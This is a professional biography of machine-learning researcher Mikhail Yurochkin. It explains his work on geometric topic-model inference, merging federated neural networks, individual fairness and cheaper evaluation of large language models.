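# Mikhail Yurochkin: a professional biography

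## Doctoral work on topic models at Michigan, to 2018

Mikhail Yurochkin is a statistician and machine-learning researcher. He received his PhD from the University of Michigan in 2018, then worked at IBM Research and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, where he became manager of the Statistical Large Language Modeling group. In November 2025, he listed his position on his homepage as Staff AI Scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models of Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), where he leads work on the mix of training data for large language models.

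His advisor at Michigan was XuanLong Nguyen, who worked on the theory of Bayesian hierarchical models. In a Bayesian model, every unknown quantity has a probability distribution, which the data then narrow; a hierarchical model arranges these unknowns in layers. Nguyen gave a talk on the subject, *An optimal transport based theory of hierarchical Bayesian inference*, at Michigan State University in April 2014. Yurochkin's dissertation, *Geometric Inference in Bayesian Hierarchical Models with Applications to Topic Modeling* (2018), addressed the hours or days it could take to fit these models to a large collection of text. Triangles are a fair summary of its geometric approach. In his thesis slides, dated 16 April 2018, he counted 31 of them among the 54 images and guessed that thousands more had appeared in the university's West Hall over the previous four years.

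### Topics as the corners of a triangle

A topic model treats each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a probability distribution over words. In a newspaper archive, one topic might give high probability to "ballot", "recount" and "Florida", and another to "tablespoon", "oil" and "sugar". The statistician must infer both the topics and their proportions in each article from word counts alone, without labels.

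The best-known topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan brought to machine learning in 2003. It describes an imaginary process for generating a document. The process first draws the document's topic shares, such as 50% topic A, 30% B and 20% C. Then, for each word position, it picks a topic according to those shares and a word from that topic. The shares come from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of non-negative numbers that sum to one. Its symmetric form has a single parameter, α. When α = 1, all combinations of shares are equally likely. Values near 0 make almost every document about a single topic, and large values make most documents nearly even blends.

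Suppose a vocabulary has three words, "ball", "vote" and "bank". Topic A gives them the probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), topic B (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and topic C (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). Each list is a point, and the three points form a triangle. A document that is 50% topic A, 30% topic B and 20% topic C has word probabilities 0.5A + 0.3B + 0.2C = (0.45, 0.31, 0.24), a point inside the triangle. A 100-word document with these probabilities might contain the words 47, 30 and 23 times, so the observed point lies slightly off the true one. Inference means recovering the triangle's corners from many such observed points. Once the corners are known, a document's position gives its topic shares. With thousands of words and dozens of topics, the triangle becomes a simplex, its equivalent in higher dimensions with more corners, but the same reasoning applies.

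Two families of methods dominated the field. Gibbs sampling repeatedly redraws the topic label of every word at random until the draws settle, which is accurate but slow. Variational inference replaces the exact answer with a simpler approximation, which is faster but often less accurate. Yurochkin and Nguyen argued in *Geometric Dirichlet Means algorithm for topic inference* (2016) that both methods focus on the labels of individual words, which are redundant because swapping the names of two topics throughout leaves the likelihood unchanged. Summing over the labels removes them from the problem and leaves the triangle.

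### Geometric Dirichlet Means

Their algorithm searches for the triangle that lies closest to the documents. With $\bar w_m$ for the word frequencies of document $m$, $N_m$ for its length and $B$ for the triangle, the quantity to minimise is

$$G(B)=\sum_m N_m \min_{x\in B}\lVert x-\bar w_m\rVert^2 .$$

Yurochkin and Nguyen proved upper and lower bounds on LDA's likelihood in terms of squared distances of this kind, which makes $G$ a reasonable substitute for the likelihood. Minimising $G$ exactly is hard, so the algorithm approximates the solution in two steps.

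The first step is k-means clustering, a standard procedure that sorts the documents into K groups, each around its own mean. The cluster means make poor estimates of the topics, because every cluster contains mixed documents that pull its mean inward. They do point in useful directions. The second step therefore draws a ray from the centre of the data, $C$, through each cluster mean $\mu_k$, and extends it by a factor $m_k$:

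$$\beta_k = C + m_k(\mu_k - C).$$

By default, the ray extends as far from the centre as the farthest document in that cluster. In the three-word example, the centre is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If the first cluster's mean is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), stretching the ray by a factor of 1.75 gives (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), which is topic A. If extending a ray produces negative probabilities, the algorithm sets them to zero and rescales the rest.

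Yurochkin and Nguyen proved that the estimates converge to the true topics either when the triangle is equilateral and the number of documents grows, or when α shrinks towards zero. Both proofs assume that the documents' exact word probabilities are known, which amounts to assuming very long documents.

For a test on real text, they used 1,738 documents from the NIPS machine-learning conference, with 4,188 distinct words. They compared Geometric Dirichlet Means with Gibbs sampling, variational inference and RecoverKL, a fast matrix method that assumes every topic has an "anchor word" found in no other topic. With ten topics, Geometric Dirichlet Means took 50 seconds, RecoverKL 1.1 minutes, Gibbs sampling 10.5 minutes and variational inference 25.2 minutes. They measured accuracy by perplexity on held-out documents, which is roughly the number of equally likely words that the fitted model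 leaves open at each position. Lower perplexity is better. Geometric Dirichlet Means scored 1,061, against 924 for Gibbs sampling, 1,235 for RecoverKL and 1,953 for variational inference.

On real text, the geometric method was twelve times as fast as Gibbs sampling but less accurate, with perplexity 8 to 19% higher across the four topic counts tested. The evidence for equal accuracy comes from simulated data, where a version with tuned ray lengths was almost indistinguishable from Gibbs.

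### Finding the number of topics

Geometric Dirichlet Means requires the number of topics in advance, which an analyst with a new archive rarely knows. The usual solution is a Bayesian nonparametric model, which infers the number of components, such as topics or clusters, from the data. The hierarchical Dirichlet process (HDP), the standard nonparametric topic model, lets the number of topics grow with the collection without an upper limit. Fitting it by sampling is even slower than fitting LDA.

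Yurochkin, Guha and Nguyen (2017), in *Conic Scan-and-Cover algorithms for nonparametric topic modeling*, compared the task to standing in the middle of a dark triangular room with a flashlight and looking for the corners. Aritra Guha was also in the Michigan statistics department. Their algorithm runs as follows:

1. Find the centre of the documents and measure everything from there.
2. Pick the document farthest from the centre. It lies roughly in the direction of a corner.
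3. Open a cone around that direction, wide enough to take in all documents within about 66 degrees. Turn the cone towards the average direction of the documents inside it, and repeat until it stops moving.
4. Record a topic if the cone holds more than 0.1% of the documents. Either way, remove its documents from the search.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when every remaining document is closer to the centre than the median document.

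The number of recorded cones is the estimated number of topics. A final pass over all the documents refines the directions and sets the distance to each corner. In the three-word example, the corners lie 120 degrees apart as seen from the centre, so a cone around one corner cannot reach the next, and three cones cover the whole triangle. With more topics, gaps open between the cones near the middle. The stopping radius in step 5 is meant to keep the algorithm from mistaking documents in those gaps for extra corners.

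In simulations with between 5 and 50 true topics, the method consistently recovered the exact number. It was less accurate on short documents. The fewer words a document has, the farther its observed point is from its true position, and the method is sensitive to such outliers because its search begins with the farthest point. With 15 true topics and documents of 25 words, the algorithm missed four topics on average; at 50 words it was off by about one. From 75 words upward, it matched the accuracy of a Gibbs sampler that was given the true number of topics.

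On about 130,000 New York Times articles, the geometric algorithm found 159 topics in 19 minutes, while HDP found about 221 in 35 hours. Both found a topic on Mike Tyson and boxing and another on the Timothy McVeigh case, which an 80-topic LDA model missed. Nobody can check the figure of 159, because a real archive has no true number of topics. The Bayes factor, a conventional model-selection criterion, favoured 80, the smallest number considered. Yurochkin and his co-authors attributed the disagreement to real text departing from LDA's assumptions, which affects the Bayes factor more than a geometric search.

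### Skewed triangles and central documents

The first algorithm breaks down when the conditions in the 2016 proofs don't hold. In a lopsided triangle, the cluster means no longer lie on the lines from the centre to the corners, so the rays miss the corners. When α is large, the documents are concentrated near the middle, and even the farthest one may be well short of a corner. Yurochkin's 2018 slides illustrate this failure under "ongoing work", beside a new approach meant for any α and any triangle.

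*Dirichlet Simplex Nest and Geometric Inference* (Yurochkin, Guha and colleagues, 2019) presented the new approach the next year, after he had moved to IBM. The other authors were Nguyen and Yuekai Sun, also of Michigan's statistics department, who became a long-term collaborator. The Dirichlet Simplex Nest is a broader model than LDA. Points still fall inside a simplex according to a Dirichlet distribution, but the observations around them can be continuous measurements or counts as well as words.

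The algorithm, Voronoi Latent Admixture (VLAD), uses the fact that any triangle is a stretched equilateral triangle. The covariance matrix of the data, which measures how far the points spread in each direction, contains that stretch. If the columns of $B$ are the corners and $S$ is the covariance of the topic shares, then without noise the data have covariance $\Sigma = BSB^{\top}$. VLAD rescales the data so that the spread is equal in all directions, which makes the triangle equilateral. It then runs k-means and maps the cluster means back to the original space, where they line up with the corners.

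The remaining step is to determine how far to extend the rays, which does not require any document to lie near a corner. By symmetry, the same factor works for every corner, and it depends only on α and the number of topics. VLAD finds this factor by simulation. It draws shares from a Dirichlet distribution, clusters them, and measures how far the cluster means fall short of the corners. If α is unknown, the algorithm picks the value whose implied covariance best fits the observed covariance.

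In a toy problem with a skewed triangle and α = 2.5, VLAD came close to the accuracy of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a general-purpose sampler, and took under a second, compared with ten minutes for the sampler. On 30,000 points of count data, VLAD took seven seconds, while 40 iterations of the sampler took 14 hours. The older ray method was accurate only when the triangle was close to equilateral, even when it was given the true α.

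The result on news text was less dramatic. In the table of New York Times figures, the first three rows come from Yurochkin and colleagues (2017) and the rest from Yurochkin and colleagues (2019).

| Method | Topics | Perplexity | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDP, Gibbs sampling | about 221 | 1,477 | 35 hours |
| LDA, Gibbs sampling | 80 | 1,520 | 5.3 hours |
| Conic Scan-and-Cover | 159 | 1,568 | 19 minutes |
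| LDA, stochastic variational inference | 80 | 1,669 | 40 minutes |
| VLAD | 80 | 1,767 | 6 minutes |
| Geometric Dirichlet Means | 80 | 1,777 | 30 minutes |
| RecoverKL | 80 | 2,365 | 17 minutes |

VLAD was five times faster than its predecessor but hardly more accurate, because most articles lay near the corners of the simplex (VLAD estimated α at 0.05), where the older method already works. The correction for shape mattered more on daily price changes of 55 companies. VLAD fitted held-out days about as well as the older method (an average distance of 0.300 against 0.294), but its simplex was far more compact, with a volume of 0.14 against 1,499.

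The theory has gaps. When the data are noisy, the proven error bound includes a term that more data does not remove. Yurochkin and his coauthors could not prove that the data always determine α, and their argument assumes a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, in which no topic is more common than another. In their simulations, VLAD still found the right directions when the distribution was not symmetric.

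### Transport, interactions and moving topics

Two papers from 2017 went beyond topic models. The first, *Multilevel Clustering via Wasserstein Means* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2017), with Yurochkin as third author, used optimal transport. This method compares two distributions by the least work, measured as mass times distance, needed to move the mass of one onto the other. Suppose half a load of sand lies at kilometre 0 and half at kilometre 1, and the target is half at 0 and half at 3. The best plan leaves the first half in place and moves the second half two kilometres, which takes 0.5 × 2 = 1 unit of work. This minimum is the simplest form of the Wasserstein distance. K-means clustering is a problem of the same type, since it seeks the K-point distribution closest to the data in a version of the distance that uses squared lengths. The paper applied the idea at two levels at once, clustering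 the data inside each group and clustering the groups by treating each as a distribution.

The second paper, *Multi-way Interacting Regression via Factorization Machines* (2017), dealt with regression, the prediction of one quantity from several others. Predictors often act in combination, as when the effect of a season on sales depends on the product, and 30 predictors allow more than a billion combinations. Yurochkin, Nguyen and Nikolaos Vasiloglou of the software company LogicBlox built a Bayesian model that selects the combinations that matter, with no fixed limit on how many predictors each involves. They tried it on retail demand and on interactions between genes.

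The last part of the dissertation returned to topics and allowed them to change over time. In a journal archive, for example, topics drift over decades and new ones appear. Yurochkin's method estimates the topics of each new batch of documents separately, then matches them to the topics already found. A match scores higher when the two topics are similar and when the older one has appeared often. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure for optimal one-to-one assignment, finds the set of matches with the highest total score, and any topic without a good match is added as new. The same procedure can merge topics estimated on separate machines from separate sources, so the work can run in parallel. He later published the method with Nguyen, Guha and two others in *Scalable inference of topic evolution via models for latent geometric structures* (Yurochkin, Fan and colleagues, 2019).

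In the abstract for his dissertation defense, Yurochkin called the approach several orders of magnitude faster than existing ones, but the direct comparison in his slides shows a speedup of about two orders of magnitude. On 400,000 early journal articles, his method took 24 minutes and the established dynamic topic model took 56 hours, each on one processor core, with perplexities of 1,181 and 1,194 respectively. The parallel version of his method processed three million Wikipedia articles in 12 minutes on 20 cores.

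## Model fusion and fairness at IBM, 2018 to 2022

Yurochkin joined IBM Research between April 2018, the date on his thesis slides, and May 2019, when a conference paper listed him at IBM Research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The paper also listed him at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, a joint venture with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Darrow (2017), in *IBM Ponies Up $240 Million For Watson Artificial Intelligence Lab at MIT*, reported the lab's founding on 7 September 2017. According to MIT, IBM planned to invest the $240 million over ten years, and more than 100 scientists, professors and students were to do joint research at IBM's Cambridge laboratory and on the neighbouring MIT campus.

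The lab brought Yurochkin, an IBM employee, together with MIT researchers, but his most frequent collaborator, Yuekai Sun, was still at Michigan. Yurochkin's homepage lists 17 works with Sun from 2019 to 2022, starting with the Dirichlet Simplex Nest. His research in these years was mainly on model fusion, which combines separately trained models into one, and individual fairness, the requirement that a model treat similar people similarly.

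### Why averaging weights fails

Federated learning trains a shared model from data that stay with their owners, such as hospitals or phone users. Each owner trains a neural network locally and sends its weights to a server, which combines them. The standard method, federated averaging (FedAvg), takes the mean of each weight across the networks.

Suppose two networks, A and B, each have one input and two hidden neurons. Each neuron multiplies the input by its weight and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network's output is the sum of the two results. Network A has the weights (1, −1) and network B has (−1, 1). For an input of 3, A computes 3 + 0 and B computes 0 + 3. For an input of −3, both again give 3. Both networks compute the absolute value of the input, but their neurons are in opposite order. Averaging them weight by weight gives (0, 0), a network whose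 output is always zero. If B's neurons first swap places, the average is (1, −1), which still computes the absolute value.

A layer of L neurons has L! equivalent orderings, and two networks with different random starting weights are unlikely to end up with the same one. *Federated Learning with Matched Averaging* (Wang, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from image recognition in which filter 0 of one network and filter 23 of another both picked out a horse's legs. FedAvg spoiled this feature by averaging filter 0 of the first network with filter 0 of the second.

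FedAvg can reduce the problem by giving every network the same random starting weights. This doesn't help with networks that already exist, for instance when the original data are lost or privacy law forbids sharing them.

### Letting the merged network grow

Yurochkin, Agarwal and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Federated Learning of Neural Networks*, addressed this case with a method called Probabilistic Federated Neural Matching (PFNM). All six authors worked at IBM. The method reuses the matching step that Yurochkin and colleagues had developed for topics that change over time, with neurons in place of topics. It assumes a common pool of "global" neurons, and treats each local network as a set of noisy copies of some of them. For networks with one hidden layer, it works as follows:

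1. Write each hidden neuron as a list of its incoming weights, its bias (a constant added to its input) and its outgoing weights. For images of 784 pixels and ten classes, the list has 795 numbers.
2. Set one network aside. Score every pairing of its neurons with the global neurons found in the other networks. The score is higher when the weights agree and when many networks already share the global neuron.
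3. Score the alternative of adding each neuron to the pool as a new global neuron.
4. Use the Hungarian algorithm to find the assignment with the highest total score. No two neurons from the same network may share a global neuron.
5. Repeat with another network set aside until the assignments settle, then average the matched neurons.

Step 3 allows the merged network to grow. With $J$ networks in total, matching a local neuron to a global neuron shared by $m$ of the others adds $2\log\frac{m}{J-m}$ to the match's score. Creating the $k$-th new neuron adds $-2\log\frac{kJ}{\gamma_0}$, where $\gamma_0$ controls how readily the pool expands. With ten networks and $\gamma_0=1$, a global neuron found in eight of the others adds 2.8, and one found in only one other adds −4.4. The first new neuron adds −4.6 and the second −6.0. A local neuron that resembles nothing in the pool can therefore stay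 separate, but the penalty grows with each addition.

The researchers tested PFNM on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. They divided each dataset among up to 30 simulated owners, either evenly or with very unequal sizes and class proportions. For each owner, they trained a network with 100 neurons per hidden layer. PFNM then merged the networks in a single exchange of weights. The merged network was consistently more accurate than the individual networks and than FedAvg, even though FedAvg's networks started from shared weights. Merging 30 single-layer networks took 40 seconds on MNIST and 500 seconds on CIFAR-10, using two processor cores.

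An ensemble, which keeps all the networks and averages their predictions, was about as accurate as PFNM on MNIST but needs far more storage and computation. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble's lead grew with the number of owners. More owners meant less data for each and so weaker local networks, and PFNM works well only when the networks it merges are reasonably good. PFNM also handled only fully connected networks, in which every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next, while the best image and text models of the time had other designs.

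### One layer at a time

Hongyi Wang, of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, worked on this limitation during an internship at IBM. He wrote *Federated Learning with Matched Averaging* with Yurochkin, Sun, Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Wisconsin and Yasaman Khazaeni of IBM. Wang and Sun were later among Yurochkin's co-authors on K2-V2, a large language model.

Wang and colleagues first extended the matching to convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, and to LSTMs, which process text in sequence. The direct extension worked on a four-layer image network but broke down on VGG-9, which has nine layers. Reordering one layer changes the order of the inputs to the next, so the best matches in different layers depend on each other, and finding them all jointly is computationally intractable. Their solution, Federated Matched Averaging (FedMA), has the owners retrain between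 layers:

1. The owners send the server their first-layer weights, and the server matches and averages them.
2. The server returns the merged layer. Each owner freezes it and retrains all the layers above it on local data, so that they adapt to the merged features.
3. The server and owners repeat this for each following layer.
4. At the last layer, the server takes a weighted average according to how many examples of each class each owner has. This layer needs no matching because the classes have a fixed order.

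Each pass of FedMA takes one exchange per network layer. Wang and colleagues tested repeated passes on CIFAR-10, divided unevenly among 16 owners, and on Shakespeare's plays, with each of 66 speaking roles treated as an owner. They compared FedMA with an ensemble, FedAvg, and FedProx, a variant of FedAvg that keeps local networks close to the shared one. On CIFAR-10, they allowed FedMA 11 passes of nine exchanges, and FedAvg and FedProx 99 exchanges each.

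| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Shakespeare accuracy | Size relative to one local network |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 86.29% | 46.63% | 1 |
| FedProx | 85.32% | 45.83% | 1 |
| Ensemble | 75.29% | 46.06% | 16 and 66 |
| FedMA | 87.53% | 49.07% | 1.11 and 1.06 |

FedMA's lead over FedAvg was 1.2 points on images and 2.4 on text. Its best CIFAR-10 result used 150 passes through the local data between exchanges, against 20 for FedAvg, so the owners also did more computation. FedAvg and FedProx also ran without shared starting weights, to imitate the merging of existing models. That choice probably mattered most in the first exchange, since all the owners continue from the same averaged network afterward. The result is good evidence that FedMA makes better use of each exchange, especially when owners train for a long time between exchanges, which worsened FedAvg's results.

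Another experiment tested whether merging could remove a bias from the data. Wang and colleagues turned 95% of the training images grey in five CIFAR-10 classes and 5% in the other five, so that a network could learn to use colour to identify the class. They gave the mostly grey classes to one owner and the mostly coloured classes to another. On test images that were half grey in every class, FedMA beat a network trained on all the data together. However, the division between owners matched the bias exactly, which seldom happens with real data.

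FedMA did not yet support batch normalisation or residual connections, two standard components of deep image networks. For LSTMs, it matched neurons using only the input weights, because including the recurrent weights made the problem intractable. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) described FedMA as a remedy for PFNM's weaker performance on deep networks, and discussed it alongside a rival method that matches neurons by optimal transport. *Probabilistic Federated Learning of Neural Networks Incorporated with Global Posterior Information* (2020), by other researchers, built on the original Bayesian model and extended it to deep networks and repeated exchanges.

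### Optimal transport with Justin Solomon

Yurochkin's main MIT collaborator was Justin Solomon, of the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. They published six papers together from 2019 to 2022, most of them on optimal transport. *Hierarchical Optimal Transport for Document Representation* (Yurochkin, Claici and colleagues, 2019) used it to measure how similar two documents are. An earlier measure, the word mover's distance, finds the least movement needed to turn one document's words into the other's, where close synonyms are a short distance apart. This is slow for long documents. The new method first calculates the distances between topics, then moves topic shares instead of words. If one document is 70% sport and 30% politics and another is 20% sport and 80% politics, half of the first document has to move from sport to politics, so the distance between the documents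 is half the distance between the two topics. In classification tests, the method performed comparably to existing ones with much less computation. *A Survey on Optimal Transport for Machine Learning* (2021) noted that no method was best on every dataset, but that this one had the lowest average error relative to a simple word-count baseline.

### Fairness as a worst case

Optimal transport also underlies Yurochkin's work on fairness with Sun. Most research on fair algorithms at the time concerned group fairness, which compares statistics such as error rates between, say, men and women. A model can meet such a standard and still treat individuals unfairly. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness in 2011 as an alternative. It requires that the difference between a model's outputs for two people be at most a fixed multiple of the distance between those people.

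In *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (2019), Yurochkin, Amanda Bower (then in Michigan's mathematics department) and Sun turned this definition into a training method, SenSR. They took their idea from correspondence studies, in which researchers send employers CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. SenSR searches for similar changes to the training examples and trains the model to perform well on the changed examples.

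The search needs a distance that ignores differences irrelevant to the task. SenSR takes a set of "sensitive directions" in the data and uses

$$d(x_1,x_2)^2=(x_1-x_2)^{\top}\Sigma\,(x_1-x_2),$$

where the matrix $\Sigma$ removes any difference along those directions. Suppose two numbers describe a job applicant, years of experience and gender coded as 0 or 1, and gender is the sensitive direction. Applicants (5, 0) and (5, 1) are then at distance 0, while (5, 0) and (8, 1) are at distance 3.

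Training looks for the model $h$ that does best in the worst case:

$$\min_h\ \max_{P:\,W(P,P_n)\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_P\big[\ell(Z,h)\big].$$

Here $P_n$ is the training data, $Z$ is an example with its correct label, and $\ell$ is the loss, which measures the model's error. $W$ is a Wasserstein distance. Its transport cost is the squared fair distance between two examples with the same label, and infinite if the labels differ. The inner maximum finds the altered dataset $P$ on which the model does worst, with the total change limited to $\varepsilon$. In the example, changing an applicant's gender has a transport cost of 0, while changing their experience by three years has a transport cost of 9. If changes with zero transport cost greatly increase the loss, the model depends on something it should ignore.

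Searching over all possible datasets looks impossible, but a mathematical duality reduces it to a separate search for each example. The training loop has four steps:

1. Draw a small batch of training examples.
2. For each example $x_i$ with label $y_i$, find the altered version $x$ that maximises $\ell((x,y_i),h)-\lambda d(x,x_i)^2$. The number $\lambda$ is the price of moving away from the original.
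3. Raise $\lambda$ if the average change exceeded the budget, and lower it if the change fell short.
4. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the altered examples, then return to step 1.

The first experiment trained a network to classify words as positive or negative, using GloVe, which represents each word as a list of 300 numbers. People's names should carry no sentiment, but an ordinary network gave typically white names higher scores than typically African-American ones. To find the sensitive directions, Yurochkin, Bower and Sun took a list of 11,000 baby names from New York City and extracted the 50 main directions in which the names differed. They tested the network on 94 names, only 32 of which were on the list, and on two sentences about going out for Italian or Mexican food, which contained no names. In both tests, they measured the gap in the network's raw sentiment scores.

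| Method | Accuracy | Race gap | Gender gap | Cuisine gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95% | 7.01 | 5.59 | 4.10 |
| Deleting the sensitive directions first | 94% | 1.00 | 1.99 | 1.70 |
| SenSR, New York baby names | 94% | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| SenSR, the 94 test names | 93% | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1.11 |

SenSR removed almost all of the gap between names and lowered accuracy by about one point. Building the distance from the test names themselves (last row) gave the smallest gaps on those names, but the cuisine gap was nearly five times as large as with the broader list.

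SenSR reduced accuracy more in the second experiment, which used census data on about 45,000 people to predict whether someone earned at least $50,000 a year. The sensitive directions were race, gender and a learned combination of other features that predicted gender. Balanced accuracy, which gives both income classes equal weight, fell from 82.9% with ordinary training to 78.9% with SenSR. Changing "husband" to "wife" in a person's record left SenSR's prediction unchanged in 93.4% of cases, up from 84.8% with ordinary training, although the researchers had not named marital role as a sensitive direction. Adversarial debiasing, a group-fairness method, roughly halved the gap in error rates between men and women, but its predictions stayed the same after the husband-to-wife change in 80.7% of cases, less often than with ordinary training.

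SenSR compares predictions on altered examples with the original labels, so it enforces accuracy and fairness together. Yurochkin and Sun separated the two in *SenSeI* (2020), which they presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2021. Their method keeps the ordinary loss on the original data and adds a penalty for the largest average difference in output between the examples and comparable versions of them. The penalty compares only outputs, so it does not depend on the labels. Changing its weight trades accuracy against fairness.

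By 2022, Yurochkin, Sun and their co-authors had extended individual fairness to rankings, to gradient boosting (a method that combines many decision trees) and to correcting the outputs of already-trained models. In 2020, Yurochkin and three other co-authors applied the worst-case approach to discrimination in lending.

### Who decides which people are similar?

All these methods depend on the chosen distance. The worst-case search misses real discrimination if the distance ignores too little, and the model loses information it legitimately needs if the distance ignores too much. The error bound in SenSR's mathematical guarantee includes a term for mistakes in the distance, which more training data will not reduce unless the distance itself improves.

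Debarghya Mukherjee, Yurochkin, Moulinath Banerjee and Sun addressed the problem in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020). Their first method, FACE, uses groups of examples that someone considers comparable, such as a list of names. It finds the directions in which members of a group differ and ignores them when measuring distance, much as SenSR had done with the baby names. The second method, EXPLORE, uses pairs of examples that people have labelled comparable or not, and fits the matrix $\Sigma$ to those judgments. Either method can supply the distance for a training method such as SenSR.

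This answers the practical part of the objection, because an expert who could never write down a matrix can often say whether two CVs deserve the same response. But people still have to make that judgment, and the cuisine test shows how much the result can depend on the examples they choose. Hanchen Wang and co-authors tried a related approach in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019). They collected human judgments about offenders' risk of committing new crimes and tested several ways of learning a distance from those judgments.

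*Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (2020) raises a harder objection, that people's sense of similarity may not fit any distance. Someone may see A as close to B and B as close to C, yet see A and C as further apart than those two gaps combined, which no distance allows. Even if a distance exists, the paper considers it unlikely to have a simple form such as the single matrix used by SenSR, FACE and EXPLORE. It proposes instead that people point out unfair decisions as the model makes them. Mukherjee, Yurochkin and their co-authors observed that earlier methods of this kind also need a judge who can recognise unfair treatment, and amount to learning a distance and enforcing it at the same time. That is a fair reply on the need for human judgment, but it does not show that one matrix can capture what people consider similar.

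## Language-model evaluation, routing and alignment, 2023 to 2025

From 2023, Yurochkin turned to large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one). He managed the Statistical Large Language Modeling group at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. Many of his papers from these years address tasks that others handled by running more models on more data. They use a small statistical model to make most of those runs unnecessary.

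Felipe Maia Polo, of Michigan's statistics department, interned at the lab and was first or joint first author of four papers with Yurochkin on evaluating and predicting LLM performance. Yuekai Sun, Yurochkin's collaborator in the fairness research, co-wrote all four.

On his homepage, Yurochkin says he is interested in a range of LLM problems, including evaluation, routing and efficient inference, and enjoys "exploring statistical modeling approaches to solve them". The homepage contains no statement on AI risk or governance. In early 2025, IBM published a profile of him headlined *IBM's Mikhail Yurochkin wants to make AI's "cool" factor tangible*. The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab summed up his work in its March 2025 newsletter as making AI more inclusive, accessible and relevant to everyday life.

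### Testing a model with 100 questions

Developers compare LLMs on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. MMLU, one of the most widely used, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Testing one model on HELM, a broader collection, could take more than 4,000 hours of processor time, or cost over $10,000 if the model is available only through a paid service. Developers also repeat these tests many times during training.

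Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, reduced the number of questions with item response theory (IRT), which examiners use for tests such as the SAT. IRT infers a test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from right and wrong answers. Here the test-takers are LLMs. In its simplest form, a model of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha\theta-\beta)}},$$

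where β is the question's difficulty and α is how strongly it depends on the ability. The full version allows up to 15 separate abilities. The method has five steps:

1. Collect the answers of models that have already taken the whole benchmark. For MMLU, a public leaderboard supplied results for 395 models, and three quarters of them went into the fit.
2. Estimate α and β for every question.
3. Sort the questions into 100 groups with similar values, using k-means. Keep the question nearest the centre of each group, and weight it by the group's share of the benchmark.
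4. Put these 100 questions to a new model, and find the θ that best explains its answers.
5. Estimate the full score in two ways and blend the results. One estimate is the weighted share of correct answers. The other adds the actual answers to the predicted probabilities for all the questions the model never saw.

Suppose a benchmark has ten questions, six easy ones with β = 0 and four hard ones with β = 2, all with α = 1. A new model answers one of each, getting the easy one right and the hard one wrong. The weighted share is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0, or 60%. The ability that best fits the two answers is θ = 1, which implies a 73% chance of answering each easy question correctly and 27% for each hard one. Adding the one correct answer to the predictions for the remaining five easy and three hard questions gives 1 + 3.66 + 0.81 = 5.46 out of ten, or 55%. An equal blend of the two estimates is about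 57%. In practice, the blend gives more weight to the actual answers when there are more of them, or when the IRT model predicted poorly in earlier checks.

Across four benchmarks, 100 questions per dataset were enough to estimate models' scores with an average error of about two percentage points. For MMLU, 100 questions is less than 1% of the total. Among 99 test models, the error exceeded four points only once, for a model with an extremely low score. For a model with 60% accuracy, a random sample of 100 questions would give an average error of about four points, so careful selection roughly halves the error. An error of two points is small enough for tracking a model during training, but too large for ranking two models that are one point apart.

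The method also worked well on 40 models with unusually uneven strengths, each specialised in a field such as code, biology or finance. The IRT selection was only slightly less accurate on these models than before, while choosing questions by the raw pattern of right and wrong answers worked much less well.

### Do the estimates hold for stronger models?

Developers mostly want to test new models, which tend to be better than those used to fit the method. Polo and his co-authors therefore ran a second test, fitting the method to older models and trying it on the most recent quarter of the models. The average error on MMLU was 1.9 points. This is good evidence for the next few months of releases but weaker evidence for longer periods, because the newest models in the test came out between 30 December and 18 January, just before the paper appeared in February 2024.

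Polo and colleagues warned that a rapid rise in capability, or a model that fails simple questions but answers hard ones, could cause errors. Such errors are to be expected because, with 100 MMLU questions, more than 99% of the score in the second estimate in step 5 comes from predictions. If nearly all the older models failed a group of questions, their answers give little information about which of those questions is hardest, and these are the questions on which a much stronger model will do better than they did.

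They propose refitting the method regularly with newer models. Someone has to run those models on the full benchmark, but everyone who later uses the small version can rely on the same results. The two-point figure therefore applies to models close in ability to those used in the fit, and may not hold for the much stronger models released since.

### Prompts, judges and predictions

A benchmark score also depends on how the questions are worded and formatted. In earlier research by others, small differences in the template around a question, such as its punctuation or layout, had changed a model's accuracy by as much as 76 points. Testing a model with 100 templates on all of MMLU would take 1.4 million answers.

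PromptEval, which Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) presented in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, needs about 28,000 answers, as many as testing two templates in full. It again uses IRT, but with templates as the test-takers. All the answers come from one LLM, and each template has an "ability" that measures how well the model does with it. The method spreads its questions evenly over the templates and predicts the missing answers. It can also use a template's wording to estimate its ability, so that results from one template inform the estimates for similar ones.

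The result is a range of scores instead of a single number. The median shows typical performance, the 95th percentile shows what an expert at writing prompts might get, and the 5th percentile shows what an inexperienced user might get. Estimating the two extremes takes more answers than estimating the median.

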